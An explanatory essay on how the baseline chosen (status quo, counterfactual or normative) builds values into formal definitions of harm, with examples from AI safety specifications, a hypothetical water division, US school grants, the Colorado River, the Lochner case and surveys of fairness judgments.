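# How the choice of baseline builds values into definitions of harm

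## What a baseline is and why a rule against harm needs one

In moral philosophy, law and medicine, to harm someone usually means to make them worse off, which implies a comparison. The baseline is the level of well-being with which we compare a person's actual or predicted level to decide whether they have suffered harm. Philosophers have long disagreed about which baseline is right. More recently, computer scientists who want AI systems to avoid harm have also had to choose one, because a program can't make the comparison unless both levels are specified.

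A patient dies after her doctor gives her a drug. She was ill that morning but alive, so she is worse off than she was. If the disease would have killed her that night anyway, she is no worse off than she would have been without the drug. But if the hospital owed her a standard drug that would have saved her, she is worse off than she ought to be, whatever the disease would have done untreated. Three people who each used a different one of these comparisons could agree on every medical fact in the case and still disagree about whether she suffered harm.

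*Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) describes two treatments with the same recovery rate. Doctors favour the one that never kills a patient who would have lived untreated. A record of who recovered and who died is not enough to tell the two treatments apart, because the difference depends on what would have happened to the same patients without treatment.

### Outcomes, well-being and three families of baseline

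An outcome is a result of an action that matters to the people affected, such as a patient recovering, dying, or surviving with a damaged liver. Richens and colleagues separate outcomes, which the action can influence, from context, such as the patient's medical history, which it cannot.

Well-being is how well a person's life goes for that person. Theories differ on what it consists in, and Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, says any account of harm should be compatible with different theories. She calls the overall level "welfare" and uses "well-being" only for the part of the scale above a neutral point and "ill-being" for the part below it. Utility is the number that represents well-being in a formal model, with higher numbers for better lives. In the model of Richens and colleagues, it represents the preferences of the person affected, and the agent who acts may have different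 goals.

Baselines fall into three families. A status quo baseline is how well off the person was before the action; philosophers also call it the historical or temporal baseline. Unruh gives the example of a professor with a very high IQ who takes a drug that lowers it by a few points. She is still very intelligent, but on this baseline the loss is a harm.

A counterfactual baseline is how well off the person would have been if the agent had not done what they did. Suppose a patient is about to recover when a doctor gives her a drug that delays the recovery. She is no worse off than she was an hour earlier, but she is worse off than she would have been without the drug. The counterfactual comparative account defines harm by this comparison, and Richens and colleagues call it the most widely accepted definition of harm. A counterfactual baseline can still leave open what the agent would have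 done instead. A no-action baseline is the version that assumes the agent does nothing.

A normative baseline is how well off a person ought to be, according to a minimum standard or to what they are entitled to. Someone born with a painful condition is no worse off than before, yet they fall below any plausible minimum. Unruh classes views of this kind as "non-comparative" because they hold that a person suffers harm simply by being badly off. But judging that someone is badly off means comparing their life with a threshold, so the threshold can serve as a baseline just as the other two can.

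### The common schema

All three families fit one formula. Let U be a person's utility in some outcome and B the baseline, on the same scale. The person suffers harm if U is below B, and the amount of harm is

max(0, B − U)

which is the shortfall if there is one and zero if there is not.

The "max" stops gains from cancelling losses. Suppose two people each have a baseline of 50, and one ends at 30 and the other at 90. The plain differences B − U are 20 and −40, which add up to −20, so there would appear to be no net harm. With the max, the figures are 20 and 0, and the total harm is 20 however well the second person does.

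The dead patient's health can be measured on a scale from 0 (death) to 100 (full health). She was at 40 in the morning. Without the drug, the disease would have killed her that night, leaving her at 0. The standard drug that the hospital owed her would have brought her to 70. Since she died, U is 0 whichever baseline is used. The harm is therefore 40 on the status quo baseline, 0 on the counterfactual one, and 70 on the normative one.

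The formula works with any of these values of B, and nothing in it favours one over another, so somebody has to choose the baseline. Choosing U also involves values, because somebody has to decide what makes a life go well and how to turn that into a number. But the two choices are separate. Two people could agree on the utility of every possible outcome and still disagree about which outcomes are harmful if they chose different baselines.

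Using several baselines at once does not help either. Unruh's general formula counts a person with welfare W as harmed if W is below a threshold T or below a comparative baseline C. This is equivalent to using a single baseline, the higher of T and C, and someone must still specify both.

The schema has two limits. First, because U stands for how a person fares overall, the schema measures only overall harm. In Unruh's example, a footballer twists her ankle while scoring an important goal. She may be better off overall, counting her bonus pay, and the schema would then give zero, although the twisted ankle is plainly a harm in one respect (philosophers say "pro tanto"). Second, the schema describes the state a person is in but not how they got there. Unruh separates suffering harm from harming. If Ann throws a stone that breaks Bob's nose, the broken nose is a harm, and Ann's throwing the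 stone is a case of harming. A rule for agents has to be about harming, so it needs both a shortfall and a causal link between the action and that shortfall.

### Turning "do no harm" into a formal rule

"Do no harm" works as advice to a doctor, who already knows roughly what counts as harm and what drugs do. To impose it on an AI system, engineers have to write both down. They need a world model that predicts the outcomes of the system's actions, a safety specification that marks some of those outcomes as unacceptable, and a verifier that checks that the system avoids them. These terms come from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024), which proposes building AI systems around the three parts.

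In their formal version, the world model takes a state of the world and an action and gives the probabilities of what happens next. It may give a whole set of probability distributions when nobody knows the right one. A policy is the system's way of choosing actions based on what it has observed. The safety specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of world model and policy. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system passes if the result falls within a permitted range.

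For a system that recommends drugs, the world model would describe the human body and the diseases in question. The specification might be the probability that a recommendation leaves a patient below B, and the permitted range might be anything under one in ten thousand. The verifier would then have to prove that the true probability, relative to the model, stays under that figure. Medical facts don't determine two of the numbers in this rule, the baseline and the chance of falling below it that people are willing to accept. Dalrymple and colleagues include the second in their definition as "societal risk criteria", which collective deliberation should ideally determine.

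Harm is the paper's leading example of something a specification might rule out. The paper calls "harm" a vague predicate, with borderline cases in which people dispute whether someone has been harmed. A short appendix sketches a definition that compares the utility of the outcome with a "default utility", the level that is expected or normal in the situation. This default utility is the baseline B, and it is supplied as part of the model. The appendix presents the definition as a starting point and acknowledges that applying it in a complex world model would be difficult.

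One of their requirements is that a safety specification must be possible to satisfy completely, which removes the pressure on the system to optimise. This rules out an open-ended score of how good the world is. The quantity max(0, B − U) meets the requirement because once everyone is at or above the baseline, harm is zero and cannot fall further.

The verifier's proofs are true only relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues show that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a proven guarantee holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With a one-in-a-thousand chance of error at each step, that lower bound drops to about 37 per cent after a thousand steps. They therefore suggest monitoring a running system for signs that its model is inaccurate. Such monitoring would not reveal a misplaced baseline, because if B is too low, every prediction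 can come true and every proof can be sound while people end up in a condition that others would call harm.

### Where the programme stands

The main attempt to build something of this kind has been Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple directed it from its launch in 2024. Its aim was to show that advanced AI could do useful work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so to build agreement that powerful systems should act only through a verified "gatekeeper".

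ARIA has since cut some parts of that plan and expanded others. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said the agency had stopped the strand that was to train specialised AI for the purpose because general models had improved faster than he expected and would probably acquire many of the needed abilities anyway. ARIA then dropped a planned call for applications in physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. In the revised programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Nora Ammann judges timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely than before. She had by then replaced Dalrymple as director, while he stayed on as technical adviser. The programme is due to end in late 2027. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, it has £59 million in funding, of which £22 million goes to eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for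 production-grade software and hardware.

Of the three parts, the verifier has made the most visible progress. ARIA (2026), in its call for cybersecurity projects, describes formal methods as providing mathematical proof that a system's behaviour stays within its specification. Such proofs used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties in the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. This is good evidence that proofs are getting easier to produce, but it isn't evidence about harm, because one can state a security property of code without mentioning anyone's well-being.

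The specification matters more when AI takes over the work of proving because, as Ammann points out, what people still have to trust is then concentrated in the specifications and the assumptions around them. Her thesis lists as an open problem how to make a specification's choices, such as how much risk is acceptable, legitimate to the people they affect. It also gives an example of a possible specification, an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual". This is a no-action baseline. Although it is only a brief illustration, it already means that the dead patient's outcome is compared with what would have happened if no action had been taken.

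### Prohibition and lock-in

Value lock-in means fixing present values so firmly that later people cannot revise them. If a minimum standard of health had been written in 1850 and made irrevocable, many patients whom any doctor today would call neglected would count as unharmed. The danger comes from combining a standard with a means of enforcement that nobody can undo. A system that provably never departs from its specification could become such a means, but it doesn't have to. Dalrymple and colleagues describe deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. They propose this to make the guarantees more reliable, but each renewal would also be a chance to change the baseline.

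A harm prohibition is a rule that forbids every action whose outcome leaves someone below the baseline. The possible futures it leaves open are the permitted futures, and it does not rank them. A positive value specification goes further by ranking possible futures or setting a goal to pursue. A harm prohibition may therefore seem a modest rule to fix for the long term, one that commits later generations to much less, because it leaves the choice among the permitted futures to the people who will live in them.

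But a prohibition of harm excludes the futures in which U falls below the baseline B, so someone has to choose B before the rule can exclude anything. Does such a rule leave the choice of values open, or does its baseline already contain them?

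## The same futures judged by four baselines

One way to find out how much judgments of harm depend on the baseline is to judge the same small set of possible futures against different baselines. The example here and its figures are invented.

A system divides 8 units of water a year between two farmers, Ana and Ben. Each unit gives one unit of utility to whoever receives it, and the system has to hand out all 8 in whole units. That makes nine possible divisions, from (0,8), where Ben gets everything, to (8,0), where Ana does. Ana's share always comes first. The system has a single rule, to harm no one, and its engineers are considering four baselines:

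- Last year's shares were (6,2). This is a status quo baseline.
- If the system did nothing, the farmers would get (4,1). Ana has a good pump and could draw 4 units herself, Ben could draw 1, and the other 3 would drain away. This no-action baseline is close to the one that Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, defends, which is how the person would have fared if the agent had left them alone.
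- Each farmer needs at least 3 units to get by, which gives (3,3). This is a normative baseline.
- Each farmer has an equal claim to the water, which gives (4,4). This is also a normative baseline, but it rests on what people are owed. Tahzib, in *What is the explanatory role of the harm principle*, quotes the philosopher Joseph Raz, who held that one can harm a person by denying him what is due to him, even if he ends up no worse off than before.

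The table shows who falls below the baseline in each division.

| Division (Ana, Ben) | Last year's shares (6,2) | No action (4,1) | Minimum need (3,3) | Equal entitlement (4,4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,8) | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| (1,7) | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| (2,6) | Ana | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| (3,5) | Ana | Ana | no one | Ana |
| (4,4) | Ana | no one | no one | no one |
| (5,3) | Ana | no one | no one | Ben |
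| (6,2) | no one | no one | Ben | Ben |
| (7,1) | Ben | no one | Ben | Ben |
| (8,0) | Ben | Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Permitted futures | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |

On all four baselines, (0,8), (1,7) and (2,6) harm Ana, and (8,0) harms Ben. For the other five divisions, the verdict depends on the baseline. At (5,3), Ana suffers a harm of 1 on the status quo baseline because she has one unit less than last year, and Ben suffers a harm of 1 on the equal entitlement baseline because he has one unit less than an equal share. Nobody is harmed on the other two baselines. No division is harmless on all four baselines, so applying them all at once would permit nothing.

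The choice of baseline also determines which inequalities count as acceptable. An engineer who uses last year's shares accepts that Ana gets three times as much as Ben, however that came about. One who uses the no-action figures accepts the inequality caused by their different pumps. Equal entitlement rules out any inequality, while the minimum need allows any as long as both farmers have at least 3 units.

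### Slack

As Immerman points out, harming is relational: the same action can harm one person and help another, as when a candidate in a political debate makes a devastating point about an opponent. A rule against harming anyone therefore has to compare each person with a baseline of their own. For n people, the baseline is a list of levels, B₁ to Bₙ, and the rule permits a future only if

Uᵢ ≥ Bᵢ for every person i.

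Such a list is a distribution among people, because whoever writes it decides how much each person must have and therefore how much of the supply is already committed.

Slack is the total available minus the sum of everyone's baseline levels. If the total is T, then

S = T − (B₁ + … + Bₙ).

Every permitted division gives each person their baseline level and then shares out the slack, S. With two people and whole units, there are S + 1 ways to do that. In the water example, the slack is 0 for last year's shares, 3 for no action, 2 for minimum need and 0 for equal entitlement, which gives the 1, 4, 3 and 1 permitted futures in the table. For n people, there are (S + n − 1)! / (S! (n − 1)!) ways, so three people with a slack of 3 would have ten permitted divisions. With a slack of 0, there is exactly one permitted division for any number of people.

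When slack is 0, "harm no one" specifies exactly what the system must do, rather than only ruling some actions out. Under one baseline, an engineer could replace the rule with an instruction to give Ana 6 units and Ben 2 and get the same behaviour. Under equal entitlement, the equivalent instruction would be to give each farmer 4. Both baselines leave a single future, but the futures differ because slack determines only how many remain, and the distribution in the baseline determines which.

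When slack is positive, the rule permits more than one division. On the no-action baseline, all 3 spare units could go to Ben, giving (4,4), or to Ana, giving (7,1), and the rule doesn't rank these options. If the system had some further goal, such as growing as much food as possible, it would use that goal to choose. But nobody can end up more than S above their own baseline. Even if the system could divide the water into any fraction, making infinitely many divisions permissible, Ana would still get between 4 and 7 units.

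Suppose each farmer is entitled to 5 units. Slack is then −2, so every possible division harms someone. The system could minimise total harm instead, but (3,5), (4,4) and (5,3) all have a total harm of 2. It would need another rule to decide how to share the shortfall.

### School grants and a river

American school funding has a harm prohibition of this kind, called "hold harmless". Title I provides federal grants for educating disadvantaged children, and Congress sets the total each year. In 1994 Congress decided to base the grants on more recent counts of poor children. Three years later it guaranteed every district that still qualified at least as much as it had received the year before (Hoff, 1997, *With Funding Vote, Congress Undoes Title I Solution*). Only about $100 million of the $7.4 billion in local grants was new money, so the slack available to follow the newer counts was a little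 over 1 per cent, plus whatever was freed when districts lost their eligibility. The official in charge of the programme said that districts would get basically the same amount as before. When Title I moved to newer, district-level figures two years later, experts again expected little change because of the guarantees (Education Week, 1999).

Earlier in 1997, Congress had dealt with a similar problem by raising the total. Thirty-two states stood to lose money because of new poverty data, and Congress added $101 million to make up half of each state's loss. The other way to create slack is to lower the baseline, as the present rules do. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Determining Grants Under Title I-A of the Elementary and Secondary Education Act* (2026), districts are now guaranteed 85, 90 or 95 per cent of the previous year's grant, with higher rates for districts where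 a larger share of children are poor. If the total and the list of eligible districts stay the same, slack is between 5 and 15 per cent. These guarantees apply only if Congress appropriates enough to cover them.

Districts due more than their guaranteed amount get smaller grants so that other districts can receive theirs. The Congressional Research Service's *History of the ESEA Title I-A Formulas* notes that this may weaken the targeting of money on concentrations of poverty. A district where the number of poor children is rising fast can get less than the formula would otherwise have given it, yet it has not been harmed if the baseline is last year's grant. Congress accepted this because guarantees give schools stable budgets and have helped win support for changes to the formula.

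Slack is negative on the Colorado River. A 1922 compact allocated 7.5 million acre-feet a year to each of the Upper and Lower Basins, and a 1944 treaty promised another 1.5 million to Mexico. (An acre-foot is the volume of water that covers one acre to a depth of one foot.) These baselines add up to 16.5 million. Natural flow averaged about 12.4 million a year from 2000 to 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Management of the Colorado River* (2026), so slack is about −4.1 million. In most years users take considerably more than the river supplies, and the reservoirs fall.

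A different baseline would make the shortage look smaller, even with the same amount of water in the river. The Upper Basin states use only about 60 per cent of their allotment, according to CBS News' *Federally imposed temporary solution to Colorado River Compact disagreement grows more likely* (2026), and they argue that they should not give up water for a problem they did not cause. If their baseline were their current use, about 4.5 million, and the Lower Basin and Mexico kept their full allotments, the claims would total about 13.5 million and slack would be roughly −1.1 million.

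No division can meet every claim, so the parties need a rule for who gets less than they claim. Western water law gives precedence to older rights. Brad Udall, a water scientist at Colorado State University, told CBS News that this would let about 250 farmers in Arizona dictate the water supply of 5 million people in Phoenix, which he said could not happen. The states have not agreed on an alternative. *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (Colorado River Research Group, 2026) describes how the dispute moved from negotiation to litigation, which Nevada began and Arizona joined.

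### What the example assumes

The water example has a fixed total, no uncertainty, measurable utility and the same two people in every future. Real decisions rarely have all of these features, and some of the conclusions depend on them.

If the supply rose to 10 units and the baseline stayed at last year's (6,2), slack would rise from 0 to 2. Three divisions would then keep everyone at or above their baseline, as the rule requires: (6,4), (7,3) and (8,2). If the baseline were instead a share of the supply, such as half each, it would be (5,5) and slack would be 0 again. When the shares add up to 100 per cent, the rule always permits exactly one division, however large the supply.

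Arizona has proposed a step in this direction for the Colorado. Under the proposal, described in the News-Register's *As Colorado River shrivels, states angle for advantage*, the amount of water available would depend on the river's actual flow instead of historic apportionments or projected reservoir levels. This could stop the claims from adding up to more than the river carries, but the states would still have to agree on how to share the water. They already dispute what the compact requires when the flow drops. Under the compact, the Upper Basin states will not cause the flow to fall below 75 million acre-feet over any ten years. The Lower Basin states read this as a duty to deliver that much water, so the Upper Basin would have to absorb a drought shortage. The Upper Basin states read it as a duty not to use up the water themselves, which would leave the Lower Basin to bear a shortage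 caused by drought.

When a system's own actions can change the total, for instance by repairing a leaking canal, slack has no single value. We then have to ask whether the system can bring about any future in which everyone is at or above their baseline, and if so, how many.

When outcomes are uncertain, "harm no one" can mean more than one thing. Suppose both farmers need 3 units and the system has to choose between a canal and a pipe. The canal has a 90 per cent chance of giving (4,4) and a 10 per cent chance of failing, which gives (0,8). The pipe has an 80 per cent chance of giving (4,4) and a 20 per cent chance of giving (2,6). Ana is less likely to fall below her need with the canal, but she falls further when it happens, so her expected harm is higher (0.3 units against 0.2). Her average share is 3.6 units in both cases, so a rule based only on averages would permit either, while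 a rule that allowed no chance of harm would forbid both.

*Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) draws this distinction for systems that learn how to act. Its "harm rate" is the share of people who do worse under the chosen action than they would have under another, even though the chosen action does better on average, and its "harm value" is the expected loss. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) defines the expected harm of an AI system's decision relative to a default decision, calculated with the system's own internal model. All these measures compare the decision with an alternative, so under uncertainty we have to choose a measure of harm as well as a baseline.

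The table requires very little measurement. Ana is harmed if she is worse off than at her own baseline, so there is no need to compare her well-being with Ben's. Adding up harm across people, however, requires a common scale. Measuring slack does too, unless everyone is always better off with more of some shared good such as water, in which case slack can be measured in units of that good.

The result still depends on how much well-being each farmer gets from the water. Suppose Ben's soil is so poor that he needs two units of water for each unit of utility. If the minimum is 3 units of utility for each farmer, meeting it takes 3 + 6 = 9 units of water, but only 8 are available. None of the futures now meets this baseline, although three did before.

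Without the last assumption, a person might exist in only some of the futures. That person may have no previous or alternative level of well-being to serve as a baseline, but a baseline of minimum need can apply to anyone who exists.

### Pareto improvements over a starting point

Economists have a concept close to "harm no one", the Pareto improvement, which is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. In the 1930s a school of economists led by Lionel Robbins argued that economists, as economists, should not weigh one person's gains against another's losses. That left Pareto improvements as the only changes they could call improvements.

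A harm prohibition permits only futures that leave everyone at or above their baseline, so every permitted future either matches the baseline or is a Pareto improvement over it, which makes someone better off and no one worse off. All four divisions that pass on the no-action baseline are Pareto improvements over (4,1), because they share out the 3 units that would otherwise drain away. Bargaining theorists similarly start from what each side would get if talks failed, and they treat the division of the surplus above that as a separate problem with several competing solutions.

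Nothing is a Pareto improvement over (6,2), because an extra unit for one farmer has to come from the other. But the same is true of the other eight divisions, including (0,8), where Ana gets no water, so the Pareto test doesn't rank any of the nine above another. The rule selects (6,2) only when (6,2) is the baseline.

The standard definition compares an outcome with how things were before the change. The economist James Buchanan defended this baseline in *The Limits of Liberty*, where he insisted on beginning "from where we are" and not from an idealised world whose people have a different history. The practical case for it is that people are actually in that position, and are more likely to agree to a change that makes none of them worse off. The encyclopedia entry *Pareto principle* records the objection that the test privileges the status quo, because a change that even one person vetoes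 does not count as an improvement. It adds that most sociologists object that the test does not take into account the initial distribution of resources. In the water example, Ana can veto any move towards equality because it would take water from her, so the division stays at (6,2) even if she got her 6 units by diverting Ben's stream.

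## The status quo as baseline

The historical account of harm also judges a change by whether anyone ends up below where they started. Under this account, a person suffers harm if and only if they are worse off at t₁ than at an earlier time t₀. Unruh (2024) states it in this form in *More on the Hybrid Account of Harm* and calls it the temporal account. In the formula max(0, B − U), B is the person's level at t₀ and U is their level at t₁.

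The baseline is easier to find on the historical account than on others, because nobody has to work out what would have happened or what the person was owed. Yet few philosophers accept the historical account. *What it means to suffer harm* (Zhou 2021) defends it while calling it "the most unpopular account" of harm. Counterfactual accounts remain dominant, according to *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (Wingårdh 2026), which raises a new objection to them.

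### A decline, a blocked recovery and a thief

Vera has a muscle-wasting disease. Her well-being is 60 in January and would fall to 30 by December without treatment. Her doctor slows the disease, and she ends the year at 45. On the historical account she has suffered a harm of 15. That is a reasonable description of her year, but it would be absurd to conclude that the doctor harmed her, since he left her 15 better off than she would have been. Unruh distinguishes suffering harm from harming. Vera has suffered harm, but what caused it is a separate question. A prohibition on harm that applied regardless of cause would forbid both treating her and withholding treatment, because she finishes below 60 either way.

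Tom has a broken leg. His well-being is at 40 and on course to reach 80 in six weeks, but a rival tampers with his cast, which keeps him at 40. Under the status quo baseline, the harm is zero because Tom is no worse off than before, but most people would say that the rival harmed him.

In the last case, a court makes a thief return a painting she stole a year ago, and her well-being drops from 70 to 60. The historical account counts this as a harm of 10. So does the counterfactual comparative account, because she would have kept the painting without the court's order. Defenders of either account can reply that the court harmed her justifiably, as courts do whenever they impose a fine. That reply works in a moral theory that weighs harms against other reasons, but not under a rule that prohibits all harm. If the baseline B is each person's well-being last week, the rule forbids returning the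 painting, while leaving it with the thief harms nobody, because the owner already didn't have it then.

Moving t₀ back to the day before the theft reverses these verdicts. The thief then has no claim to keep the painting, and the owner is below his baseline until he gets it back. The definition requires only "an earlier time", so somebody has to pick the date, and that choice can settle who wins a property dispute.

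### A historical baseline with a causal condition

*What it means for an event to harm* (Zhou 2024), the fullest recent defence of this baseline, proposes that an event harms someone exactly when it causes them to be worse off than they were before. Zhou presents this as a neglected version of the causal account, on which an event harms someone if and only if it causes them to be worse off. Versions of that account differ over what "worse off" is measured against.

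His definition covers only extrinsic harm, the harm something does through its effects. Smoking is harmful in this way because it leads to lung cancer, whereas pain is bad in itself. The definition is also of pro tanto harm, so being worse off in some respect is enough to count as being harmed. He leaves open whether suffering harm means being in a certain state or undergoing a certain kind of event.

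Zhou does not commit to any theory of causation either. He relies on common-sense judgments about what caused what, and he openly assumes that simple counterfactual theories of causation are false. On such a theory, one event causes another only if the second would not have happened without the first. The assumption matters for the patient whose doctor gave her a fatal drug on the day her disease would have killed her anyway. She would have been dead by the next morning with or without the drug, so on a simple counterfactual theory the drug did not cause her to be dead by then. By common-sense judgment the drug killed her, so on Zhou's definition it harmed her.

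Under the definition, Vera's doctor also did not harm her, because the disease, not his treatment, caused her decline. The definition covers Tom's case only partly. The tampering harms him if it causes new pain or costs him money he already had, but not if it only keeps him exactly as he was, because then it has not made him worse off in any respect.

A defender could say that Tom had a good prospect of recovery and lost it. But that prospect depends on what would have happened without the tampering, so counting it as part of his well-being reintroduces the counterfactual comparison. The defender could instead accept that the rival did not harm Tom and say that the rival wronged him by preventing a benefit. This is consistent, but a rule that forbids only harm would then permit the tampering.

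Unruh's threshold for being badly off would cover Tom if a level of 40 falls below it. It would not cover a healthy athlete whose rival keeps her from returning to top form.

The court's order causes the thief to be worse off in one respect, so it harms her on Zhou's definition. Adding causation cannot change this because the definition does not depend on how she got the painting.

### Protecting holdings however they arose

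As the thief's case shows on a small scale, a status quo baseline protects what people have at t₀, regardless of how they got it. When the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire in 1833, it voted £20 million in compensation for slave owners and nothing for the people they had enslaved. Measured against holdings just before abolition, only the owners lost anything.

Few people would defend that baseline if it were stated explicitly, but it is harder to notice when everyone treats the existing distribution as simply how things are. In "Lochner's Legacy" (1987), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued that American judges had made this mistake for decades. He started from Lochner v. New York (1905), in which the Supreme Court struck down a law that limited bakers to sixty hours' work a week, ruling that it violated liberty of contract. Lawyers usually describe the Court's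 error as judicial activism, meaning that judges overrode an elected legislature. Sunstein argued that the error was using the existing distribution as the baseline.

His argument can be set out in five steps:

1. The judges believed that government had to be neutral. It could protect public health or safety, but it could not take from one group simply to give to another.
2. To tell whether a law takes from someone, a judge needs a starting point. The Court used the holdings and bargains that people had under the common law, the judge-made rules of property, contract and injury.
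3. Measured from there, a minimum wage takes money from employers and gives it to workers, so it looks partisan. Leaving wages alone looks like doing nothing.
4. But the common law is law. Courts decide who owns a factory and which contracts bind, and officials enforce those decisions. An employer can offer low wages partly because the law keeps workers from using the factory, or taking food, without the owner's consent.
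5. The existing distribution is therefore partly the work of government, and keeping it is a choice that needs a defence just as changing it does.

In *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, Bernstein (2003) summarises the alleged error as treating a market order as part of nature when the common law had constructed it.

Two Supreme Court decisions on minimum wages used different baselines. In 1923 the Court struck down a minimum wage for women in the District of Columbia, reasoning that it forced employers to support people whose poverty they had no special responsibility for. In 1937 it upheld a similar law from Washington State and described public support for underpaid workers as "a subsidy for unconscionable employers". If a worker needs $12 a week to live, earns $8, and gets the other $4 from public relief, a $12 minimum takes $4 from the employer when measured against the existing wage. But if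 the baseline is a wage that covers the worker's living costs, the public has been giving the employer that same $4.

### Replies, and the value of settled expectations

Some historians reject Sunstein's account of the judges. They argue that the Court objected to "class legislation", laws that favoured one group at another's expense, and was not trying to preserve the common law as such. The centenary article *Lochner v. New York* gives this reading some support by tracing the bakers' law to pressure from competing interest groups. The Court also upheld a compulsory workers' compensation scheme in 1917, although the scheme replaced common-law rules about who pays for injuries. Bernstein notes that scholars still disagree about what Lochner's error was. These points weaken the claim about what the judges believed but don't affect the fourth and fifth steps, because whether law helped produce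 a distribution doesn't depend on what any judge thought.

Those steps also don't show that the existing distribution is unjust, since any distribution a government enforces is partly the product of law, including one a reformer would introduce. Sunstein's argument removes the presumption that the status quo is neutral, but it does not establish which baseline to use instead. Someone could still defend present holdings by arguing that people acquired them fairly. The baseline would then be what people are entitled to, which matches the status quo only where holdings were in fact acquired fairly.

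Settled expectations provide a defence of the status quo baseline that does not depend on history. People plan around what they have, and Jeremy Bentham, the English philosopher and legal reformer, even said that property is nothing but a basis of expectation. In the water example, suppose Ana planted an orchard because she had been getting 6 units of water a year. The trees take years to bear fruit and will die if she gets only 4. Cutting her share would reduce her well-being by more than 2 units' worth, and if the authorities often made such cuts, nobody would plant orchards.

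People's expectations are a good reason to give the status quo some weight. How much depends on what people have done in reliance on it and whether they have notice of a change. A ten-year transition would let Ana harvest the trees she has and plant something else. The expectations defence also supports protecting people from a sudden fall more than it supports a permanent guarantee. It can favour a baseline other than past levels, since a worker whose employer has promised her a raise next month expects more than she has now. Slave owners had settled expectations too, so anyone who gives expectations weight still has to decide whose expectations deserve it.

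### What people judge to be a loss

Surveys suggest that most people judge losses from a familiar starting point, at least in buying, renting and working. For *Fairness as a Constraint on Profit Seeking* (1986), Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler interviewed residents of Toronto and Vancouver by telephone between May 1984 and July 1985. Each person heard a short story about a firm and rated its action as completely fair, acceptable, unfair or very unfair. The researchers then grouped the first two ratings as favourable and the last two as unfavourable.

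In the best-known question, a hardware store has been selling snow shovels for $15 and raises the price to $20 the morning after a large snowstorm. Of 107 respondents, 82 per cent considered this unfair. Kahneman and his co-authors explain such answers with a "reference transaction", a relevant precedent that sets the normal price, rent or wage. In their account, customers, tenants and workers are entitled to its terms, and the firm is entitled to its usual profit.

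Many of the questions came in pairs, with different respondents answering each version. The table gives the share of people who judged each action unfair.

| First version | Unfair | Second version | Unfair |
|---|---|---|---|
| With unemployment rising, a shop cuts an employee's pay from $9 to $7 an hour | 83% | The employee leaves and the shop pays a replacement $7 | 27% |
| A company cuts pay by 7% when there is no inflation | 62% | It raises pay by only 5% when inflation is 12% | 22% |
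| A dealer starts charging $200 above list price for a popular car | 71% | The dealer ends a $200 discount and charges list price | 42% |
| A company cuts wages by 10% | 61% | It drops a regular 10% bonus | 20% |
| A profitable company cuts wages by 5% | 77% | A company that is losing money does the same | 32% |

The first pair shows that the entitlement belongs to a person, not the job. The replacement earns $2 less than the previous employee but has never earned $9 there. The answers to the second pair don't fit a status quo baseline measured in well-being. Workers lose about the same purchasing power in both versions, so by that measure they are harmed about equally. Respondents seem to have compared the number on the pay slip with last year's. In the third pair, customers pay $200 more either way, and the answers depend on whether the discount price or the list price counts as normal.

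The last pair concerns whether the firm's baseline or the workers' takes priority when the firm cannot keep both its profit and their pay at the usual level. Most respondents found it acceptable for the firm to protect its profit. Similarly, 75 per cent found it acceptable for a landlord whose costs had risen to raise the rent of a tenant on a fixed income, even though the tenant would have to move. When a table factory's costs fell by $20, 53 per cent found it acceptable for the factory to leave its price unchanged. Kahneman and his co-authors conclude that these rules do not reflect a concern for distribution.

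They also don't claim that people ought to judge this way. They use "it is fair" to mean that a substantial majority of the people surveyed think it is fair. They write that a reference transaction serves as a basis for judgment "because it is normal, not necessarily because it is just", and that terms people first consider unfair may become the reference in time.

Later experimental work supports that last point. In *What Makes a Price Fair?*, Herz and Taubinsky (2016) tested whether past transactions shape what seems fair. They report that buyers used to high prices were more likely to see high prices as fair than buyers used to low ones. Employees used to high wages were likewise more likely to see low wages as unfair. If experience creates the reference point in this way, the fact that a distribution feels normal is poor evidence that it is just, because an unjust one would come to feel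 normal too.

### The reversal test

*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) describes a way to check whether someone has a reason for preferring the status quo or is merely used to it. It defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because that option preserves the status quo. One of its examples is a study of Californian electricity customers, who chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those who already had very reliable service, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it, and 5.7 per cent chose the cheaper, less reliable service that another group had. In that other group, 58.3 per cent chose to keep their service, and 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

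Bostrom and Ord's reversal test applies when someone thinks that changing a quantity in one direction would have bad consequences overall. We ask them whether changing it in the opposite direction would also be bad. If they think so, they need to explain why no change could improve matters, and if they can't, we have reason to suspect status quo bias. Bostrom and Ord's main case is human intelligence. Many people who think it would be bad to raise intelligence by a safe method also think it would be bad to lower it, which implies that the present level is better than those just above and below it. A quantity that can take many values usually has few values that are better than their neighbors, so it would be a coincidence if the present value were one of them.

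When the total is fixed, a status quo baseline produces this pattern automatically. In the water example, the rule blocks any change to last year's shares, whatever they were. An engineer who says that 6 units for Ana is best for the farmers overall therefore needs a reason that applies to 6 in particular.

But the engineer might say instead that it is wrong to take water from people who have it, whatever the overall result. The reversal test cannot settle that, because Bostrom and Ord limit it to overall consequences and leave open whether there are other kinds of moral constraints. The test can show that someone has made the common mistake of taking the familiar division for the best one, but not that protecting what people have is wrong in itself.

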